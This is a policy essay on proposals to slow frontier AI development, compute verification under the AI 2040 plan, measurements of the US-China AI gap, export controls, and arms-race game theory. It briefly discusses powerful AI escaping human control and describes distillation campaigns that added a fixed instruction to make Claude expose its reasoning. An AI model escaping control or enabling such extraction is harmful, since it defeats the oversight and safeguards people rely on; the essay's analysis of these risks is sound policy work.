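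The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty."

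Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans, but the bill's definition covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. No one would know which models were legal until a court decided what "broad" means.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is not a law, and it sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord does not require anyone to slow development.

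| Measure | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week halt to some reinforcement learning | Temporary pause | Ended in August |
| OpenAI's halt to frontier training and testing | Temporary pause | Ended October 1 |
| OpenAI's safety documentation for training runs | Conditional halt | Company policy, still in development |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Pacing | In force until at least January |
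| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Pacing | On trial |
| White House Accord | Oversight only | In force, voluntary |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Pacing and conditional halt | Proposal |
| OpenAI's shared capability limits | Conditional halt | Proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Temporary pause, then ban | Bill before Congress |

Nothing in the table that is in force would bind a company that changed its mind.

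### What a waiting period would do to the feedback loop

Amodei compares the 60- to 90-day wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In the example based on Toby Ord's work, a new generation arrives every three months and efficiency rises 1,024-fold in a year. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to six months, so only the first two, with gains of 2 and 4 times, would fit into the year, and efficiency would rise eightfold.

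The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep using the previous model while they waited. The rule would also apply only to much more capable models, so companies would have a reason to advance in many small steps, each just short of the definition. But the most explosive growth would require the time between generations to shrink towards zero, and a fixed wait prevents that.

Anthropic's 14-day trial is a much weaker version. The company's recent training runs ended a month or two apart, so a two-week wait gives people some time to study a new model but barely delays the next one.

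### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed scenario of a slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes this as essentially an arms control deal that lets each country take its time over safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

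Two summaries, by the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, and in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), give roughly this sequence:

1. The United States and China agree to stop research on AI capabilities for a time, and the rest of the world joins them.
2. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure.
3. All new training runs stop, but data centres go on running existing models for their customers.
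4. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint regulation, in audited data centres called "whitesites".
5. AI improves rapidly in the early 2030s.
6. In the mid-2030s development pauses again, with models at the level of a human genius, so that researchers can work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend.
7. Governments allow the deployment of millions of these models, and eventually the creation of superintelligence.

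The regime would track 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips. During the first pause, inspectors would have to confirm that the declared chips were only running finished models. They could do this by rerunning random samples of the recorded work on computers they trust. A data centre using much more computing power than its recorded work required might be training a model.

The plan also rejects a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, for two reasons. It predicts that the pause would collapse within years or decades and the race would resume, perhaps between countries on worse terms. The pause also couldn't stop every secret project, and the longer it lasted, the more time such a project would have to succeed.

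Hidden chips matter less under Plan A than under a permanent ban. If the world has 20 million AI chips and 1.5 per cent of them go untracked, 300,000 chips would be hidden. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, a realistic speed for a chip from 2023, they could together repeat the training of GPT-4 in about two days. Under Plan A, the declared projects would have 66 times as many chips, so a secret project using the hidden ones would probably stay behind. The same project could produce the most advanced AI in the world under a permanent ban.

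The critics worry more about politics than about the chips. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all computing but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow. If inspectors found a training run that Washington considered dangerous and Beijing considered harmless, detecting it would not resolve their disagreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that verification cannot give either country a reason to stay in the agreement once their relative power has changed.

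Timing is an equally serious problem. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology, so if work had started in earnest in December 2026, it would have finished between December 2027 and December 2028. The AI Futures Project's own forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Friedman reports that the project judges core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring to be behind schedule or not yet started. By late 2026, Washington and Beijing had got only as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

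### What inspectors could count

Advanced chips are the easiest thing to track because very few companies can design or make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which calls the plan a wish list, describes how governments could use this concentration to control supply. They would start with the factories, where they can count every new chip. Chips that customers already own are harder to find.

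Large data centres are also difficult to hide. With their cooling, those 300,000 chips would draw around 400 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings and power lines, and the electricity company knows where the power goes. Someone could try to hide the chips by spreading them over 40 sites of 10 megawatts each, which would look much like ordinary data centres. But training one model across many distant sites is slower and more awkward.

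*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, treats proving that something doesn't exist as one of the main challenges of verification, along with the conflict between transparency and security. A country can show inspectors a data centre, but it can't show them that it has no others. The more the inspectors see, the more they could pass on to their own intelligence services.

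Nobody can count algorithms the way they can count chips. A better training method may fit on a few pages or in a researcher's head, and it makes every chip more productive. If methods kept improving at two doublings a year, the rate in Ajeya Cotra's example, the effective compute of the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would grow 64-fold in three years, to about as much as all the declared chips had provided at the start. Plan A addresses this partly by making research much more transparent, so that the world can see which methods are dangerous, but a secret project can read the published research too.

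Chip counts also can't show how a company uses its models internally, since the same model on the same chips may do permitted safety research at one time and help design its successor at another. Amodei's waiting period depends entirely on how the models are used, so checking compliance would require access to the company's logs and staff.

### What evaluators and whistleblowers add

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down. They would work inside a company, much as supervisors do at some banks, and examine training in progress as well as finished models. Early results are encouraging. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported in October that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

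According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see because they want to protect their intellectual property. This can also limit what the public sees, as in METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic. Evaluators also depend on being invited, so they can check a declared project but not find a secret one.

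Employees might reveal that their company or government is breaking an agreement. If 200 people know about the violation and each independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will do so within a year. American AI staff have shown some willingness to speak up, with several publicly endorsing the Sanders and Casar bill, which would shut down much of their own work.

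Whistleblowing would become a weaker safeguard as AI took over the research. If a secret project needed only 20 people, the chance of a leak within a year would fall to 18 per cent. Employees are also less likely to talk where they could go to prison for it, which is a particular problem in China. American negotiators would know that, as a result, an agreement that relied on whistleblowers would work better against American cheating than Chinese cheating.

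### Would China take the lead?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that it would hand the lead to China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a six-week delay across the American industry would shrink that lead by between an eighth and a quarter.

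Amodei replies that the United States can slow China down as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and finds the objection even weaker.

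The reply works for a delay of weeks or a few months. But Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and he estimates that the whole lead over China is shorter than that. A slowdown that long would need China to take part, or export controls that work much better than they have so far.

American rivals are the more immediate difficulty. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. A company that slows down alone mostly changes which company leads. OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards, citing what it had lost by pausing in September.

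### Who would write the rules?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly said that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He added that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would hold the off switch.

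Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, keep existing liability for harm and leave states free to pass stricter laws. The waiting period would also constrain the leading company most, since it would usually be the first to have a much more capable model, so it seems unlikely that a leader would propose the rule to benefit itself. Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger, because a regulator that can block training runs has great power over the companies, and a government could use that power to reward its friends.

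The rules might also be too weak. thezvi doubts that any requirement for risk reports could prevent a reluctant company from complying only on paper. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy.

### Would Washington agree?

President Trump opposes rules that would stifle AI. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he has resisted calls for more oversight, even from Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and that the Sanders and Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

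Supporters of regulation can point to the accord as a start, because it commits companies to outside evaluation that a later law could make compulsory. Several possible candidates for president in 2028 have published plans for AI, and AI 2040 relies on that campaign to push politicians towards drastic action. But the next president does not take office until January 2029. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 or 2028, any slowdown before the inauguration will depend on the companies, unless a disaster persuades the federal government to act sooner.

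Supporters of a ban object that a slowdown does not go far enough. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by insisting that the law must forbid AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If nobody learns how to control such systems, slower progress only delays the disaster. Amodei thinks companies can build them safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise, though thezvi found no explanation of how the company would recognize that it could not build them safely.

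### The rush when a pause ends

The potential for progress can build up during a pause in training. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, so that the largest training run they could do grows fourfold a year, the first run after a two-year pause could be 16 times the size of the last one before it. Researchers would also have two years of untested ideas. Capabilities could then jump further in one step than in any single step without the pause, and rivals would have a strong incentive to start training as soon as the pause ended.

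Pacing largely avoids this because training never stops. Plan A would address it by controlling the supply of chips and letting training resume under joint rules. This works only if the agreement survives. If it collapses, both countries will have large stocks of chips, new suspicions about what the other has hidden, and no agreed limit on what either may train.

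## How large the American lead over China is and how long it could last

How long the United States could slow down on its own depends on its lead over China. Most measurements from the second half of 2026 put that lead at three to seven months, towards the low end of Amodei's estimate. They differ partly because "the lead" can mean several things. An American company can be three months ahead with the models it sells and further ahead with those it has not released. It can also have many times as many chips as a Chinese rival and still lose customers because the rival charges less.

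### Months behind on benchmarks

Most estimates of the American lead compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use but not download. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this comparison roughly indicates the gap between the countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, that gave a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

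Other groups measure different things. Epoch AI averages the gap on its capabilities index over several months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's task lengths. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cybersecurity, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

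| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Index of benchmarks, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
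| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Private questions probably give a larger gap because developers can tune their models to public ones. The wider gap in cybersecurity may have a more specific cause. Epoch AI's figure is for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the defences were too hard to beat. Even so, Chinese models have been catching up in cybersecurity, since AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

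The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement, because Raschka's method adds a day for every day without a better open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, although neither Kimi nor the Anthropic model it had matched had changed.

AI also progresses more in a month than it used to. In the summer, the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's previous model was about six months behind, a smaller gap than before, but added that "the months are denser now". In September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By the end of November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis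 had changed its tests in between, which explains some of the wider gap but probably not all of it.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that the length of task open-weight models can do was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR later found that the task length for the best models was doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate open-weight models would never catch up.

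### Chips, unreleased models and adoption

The gap in chips is much larger than the gap in models. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Individual Chinese chips are also weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. A Chinese company would need 25 of the Huawei chips to replace one Rubin, before allowing for the extra electricity and the difficulty of making so many chips work together.

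The benchmark comparisons don't include unreleased models. At least one of the three models Anthropic was using internally in early November had finished training in July, so Anthropic's researchers may have been three or four months ahead of the public. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but outsiders know much less about them. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training than American companies do, the real gap is larger than Raschka's three months.

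The evidence on adoption is more mixed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used in August 2026 were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. However, closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are a year apart and OpenRouter is a small part of the market, but they suggest that developers use Chinese models in bulk for cheap work and pay for closed ones when quality matters. Models that are free to download can also be hard to run. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 AI chips.

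### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May paper, Anthropic describes two ways that competition between the United States and China could turn out by 2028. The argument depends on four premises:

1. AI capable of transforming economies and armies will arrive by about 2028, so governments have little time to act.
2. Computing power matters most in building it, and better algorithms cannot make up for a shortage of chips.
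3. Chinese companies have stayed close by getting around American export controls and copying American models.
4. The countries that lead in AI will shape its rules, and a Chinese lead would make automated repression cheaper and easier to export.

In the first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the abilities that American companies release in 2028. The lead attracts allies and gives Washington leverage to get Beijing's cooperation on AI safety and trade.

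In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the lag by adopting AI faster. Its hackers get into more of the world's infrastructure, and much of the developing world buys cheap, good-enough AI from data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba.

Anthropic thinks three kinds of policy would determine which of these outcomes occurs. First, Washington would crack down on chip smuggling, Chinese use of overseas data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment. Second, it would make clear that copying American models without permission is illegal, and help companies share what they know about such copying. Third, it would promote exports of American AI. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage and does not claim that either side would win permanently.

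All of these policies would benefit Anthropic's business by slowing its cheapest competitors, protecting its models and helping it sell abroad. Mozilla reported in September that an open-weight model two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 cost 30 per cent as much, which is a serious threat to a company with such large spending commitments. The argument could still be right, but its premises need support from someone with less to gain.

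### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared the paper to religious dogma in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI.

Ding first objected to the deadline. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and sixteen months later the date was 2028. Ding has been hearing that transformative AI is two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. This is a fair complaint about past predictions. But he was writing before METR published its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, and he wrote little about AI improving itself in his essay.

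Ding's objection about how quickly armies could use new AI is stronger. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new military ability into the field in weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies with many uses and found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics rather than in dramatic new weapons. Hacking is the obvious exception to this pattern of slow adoption.

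Ding also doubts that China would be better at adopting AI. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong local suppliers, and he finds that its military uses civilian technology less efficiently than the American military does. If he is right, China could have models nearly as good as America's and still get less out of them.

He also rejects the choice between one American and one Chinese system. The American company Perplexity, for instance, has offered subscribers a Kimi model and a DeepSeek model that it retrained to remove censorship. He doubts that China keeping pace in AI would spread repression around the world, since the internet did not spread democracy the way many people once expected.

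### Does computing power decide the outcome?

There is good evidence that overseas computing power matters a lot to Chinese AI developers. Moonshot, for example, usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person familiar with the company said computing power available in China could not make up the shortfall.

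Chinese companies have also found ways to get better results from limited computing power. Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Anthropic replies that finding such improvements takes many experiments, which also need chips. American companies can also use any improvement they learn about, and they gain more from it because they have more chips. Better algorithms can therefore help a company with few chips stay competitive, but they're unlikely to give it a lasting lead.

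### Do export controls build up China's chip industry?

Ding worries that controls encourage China to build its own advanced chips and a supply chain that future controls couldn't restrict. Anthropic sees little evidence of this, noting that Huawei's output is falling as a percentage of Nvidia's. But Huawei's output could still be growing. If Nvidia's production tripled while Huawei's fell from 4 to 2 per cent of it, Huawei would be making 50 per cent more than before.

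Both effects could occur, but at different times. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen soon and China to become less vulnerable to foreign controls later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Huawei's systems could sustain long training runs.

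Whether the controls are worthwhile therefore depends partly on when AI becomes decisive. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 or 2028, China will have to rely on the chips it can get now. If that happens in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped create a rival industry by then.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They contrast this with the United States, where a congressional commission in 2024 proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

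Beijing's best-known AI policy, AI+, aims to put AI into factories, offices and public services. *AI 2027* predicted that China would begin nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, but this had not happened by August. Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip have also been weak since Washington eased its rules on selling it. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably want every good chip it could get, though Beijing may think dependence on American suppliers is the greater danger.

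On the other side, Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors, and to Chinese strategists who hope AI will help their army overtake the American one. This shows China wants to be strong in AI, which is a much broader aim than reaching superintelligence first. The evidence favours Rendall and colleagues for now, but the Chinese government could change its mind quickly, and outsiders might not find out for some time.

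### How a lead shrinks

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, works better if the developer can also record the reasoning behind those answers. Anthropic says people linked to Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It also attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, 12 million over two weeks to DeepSeek, and 3.4 million to Zhipu.

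These figures come from Anthropic and concern its competitors. In September the FBI and two other American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's quality and credits changes to the model's architecture.

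By Anthropic's count, Alibaba was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges, yet Moonshot has the better open-weight model. So the amount of copying can't determine which Chinese company does best. thezvi thinks distillation explains part of Kimi K3's success, but nowhere near all of it. The newsletter Interconnects AI argues that people overlook training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. Leading American companies pay huge sums for new ones, and companies close behind them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

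Distillation still seems to save Chinese companies a good deal of time. Reuters' sources said better safeguards had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and slowed Moonshot, which began copying from Google's and Meta's models instead.

**Rented overseas computing** lets a Chinese company use advanced American chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Moonshot recently dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. No public total exists, but Moonshot expects that losing access would double the time between its major models, which suggests that this is one of the largest channels.

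**Smuggling** brings the chips themselves into China. In one case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Assuming $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, those servers would hold about 62,500 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could repeat GPT-4's training in about nine days.

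**Theft** of a model's weights would give a rival the whole model at once. There is no good public estimate of how often weights have been stolen. A company can count suspicious accounts but would not notice a careful theft, so theft is the hardest channel to plan for.

**Open publication** spreads methods through papers and whole models through released weights. Nobody has a good measure of how many months this saves Chinese companies. It helps American companies too, since they can study and build on Chinese releases. Companies in both countries may be starting to share less. Anthropic withholds its most valuable research results, and Alibaba kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private.

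### The controls in late 2026

On November 15, the US government announced a rule, effective November 19, against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on shipments.

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and that linked data centres sharing work are counted together. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to such a company. The Business Times puts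 the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the realistic speed used above, 750 chips would need about two years to repeat GPT-4's training, so a company below the limit could run small experiments but not train a frontier model.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Some data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case. The rule's strength will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants.

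The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may also face a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, and had pushed for a law to give it that authority. The House passed a bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

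American policy has loosened some limits as well as tightened others. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China. This made legal sales of the H200 possible, though few orders followed.

China proposed controls of its own on October 16, covering 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. The draft is therefore unlikely to stop most open-weight releases, but it would give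 Beijing a way to hold back a model it considered too valuable to share.

The American rule could widen the gap within months. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 may slip into 2027, and Moonshot's Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. If no better open-weight model came out before July 2027, the lag by Raschka's method would grow from three months to ten. Another Chinese company will probably release a better one before then, so ten months is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could reach nine months.

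### What happens to a six-month gap

In this hypothetical case, the follower is six months behind when AI doubles the leader's pace, and the follower's pace stays the same. One unit of progress in the table is what either side achieved in a month before the speedup, and zero is the follower's position today.

| Months from now | Leader | Follower | Gap in progress | Months since the leader was where the follower is |
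|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 9 |

After a year, the gap in progress has tripled, and the follower would need 18 months at its old pace to reach the leader's current position. If that pace was 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap has grown from 7.5 points to 22.5.

The last column shows the kind of lag that Raschka measures. It doesn't change for the first six months because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached before speeding up, so someone watching only this figure would not notice the acceleration during that time.

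The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether Chinese companies have been left behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025, when Anthropic's pace doubled by METR's estimate. If the whole American frontier had doubled its pace and Chinese companies had not sped up, the lag would have reached about eight and a half months by December 2026. Even a speed-up of 1.4 times, METR's figure when it included models from all developers, would have produced a lag of about six months, but Raschka found a lag of three months.

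The two lags come from different indexes, and the gap in cybersecurity is closer to six months. But the most likely explanation is that Chinese companies sped up too. They have their own coding agents, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for AI research. A leader's faster progress also gives its followers better models to copy. The gap will therefore grow as in the table only if the new controls and safeguards against distillation keep followers from benefiting from the leader's progress.

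If the follower steals the leader's best model after 12 months, the gap falls from 18 units to zero overnight. Whether it reopens, and how fast, depends on how well the follower can use the model. Within six months, the follower will be six units behind again if its pace stays the same, or three units behind if the stolen model makes it 50% faster. To keep up, it would have to match the leader's new pace, which is hard with far fewer chips for running copies of the model and testing their ideas.

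One theft would therefore erase the lead only temporarily. But if the follower could steal the latest model every six months, the gap would never exceed six units, and Anthropic's 12-to-24-month lead would be impossible, however few chips China had.

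## Why rivals might race despite a shared danger

People who want their country to race expect the winner to gain something lasting, since a lead of three to seven months would hardly be worth racing for if the loser could catch up and carry on as before. Many of them also accept that powerful AI could escape human control and kill everyone, including the winner's citizens, so they must think losing would be very bad.

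### What would make a lead decisive

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage: a lead big enough to achieve "complete world domination". An ordinary lead falls far short of this. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Washington can't dictate Russian policy, because Russia could destroy American cities.

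*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) sets two conditions for AI to give a country this kind of military advantage. The leap in military power would have to be sudden, because a gradual one would give rivals time to match it or interfere. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

A country may need a very large lead in AI to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI, but not one with level-29 AI. So far Chinese companies seem to have sped up along with American ones, which has kept the gap small. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap, but the faster it went, the more likely the leader would be to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

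### Submarines, missile defence and cyberattack

Rendall and colleagues list the main ways people think AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. It might find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, adds unstoppable cyberattacks to the list in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that countermeasures could thwart such methods and would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome.

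Arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea, and AI gives its rival a 90 per cent chance of sinking each one. There is still a 41 per cent chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. A missile defence that stops 99 per cent of warheads would let through about three out of 300. The defender can add decoys, build more missiles or make its submarines quieter, and its own AI could help it hide its weapons. The attacker needs sensors and interceptors that take years to build, however quickly AI designs them.

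Cyberattack is a harder case, because one flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once, and an attacker needs no factories to exploit it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that even states with strong cyber forces had found it difficult to do severe, targeted damage, and that few cyberattacks had mattered much in recent wars. This record is weaker evidence now that AI is so much better at hacking. But an attacker can't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery, and if its first attempt failed, it could lose its own cities to retaliation.

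A decisive advantage over a nuclear power before 2030 therefore looks unlikely, but nobody can rule it out, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. This uncertainty is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, and also to doubt confident claims that AI will find every submarine.

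### Why a false belief is enough

Governments may have to act on their beliefs before anyone knows whether Fearon is right. Brundage warns that if a state thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it could feel overwhelming pressure to strike first, even on incomplete information.

People who want the United States to race encourage this belief in public. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who reads this has reason to race if they believe that the Americans think AI can find submarines and might act on that belief, even if the official doesn't share it.

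Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This disbelief makes a war over superintelligence less likely, but it also makes policymakers careless about losing control of AI.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Supporters of racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, sometimes without using the term. In this game, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that AI fits this description. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the supporters' view with the payoffs below. Each cell lists the American payoff first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

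| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut two of the payoffs. The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. The payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so even the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. Their case for restraint therefore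 depends heavily on deterrence and agreements that make a rival less likely to race.

### The race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think a race would be much more dangerous than that. It could lead to war, to loss of control over AI, or to a few people seizing power at home. If so, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
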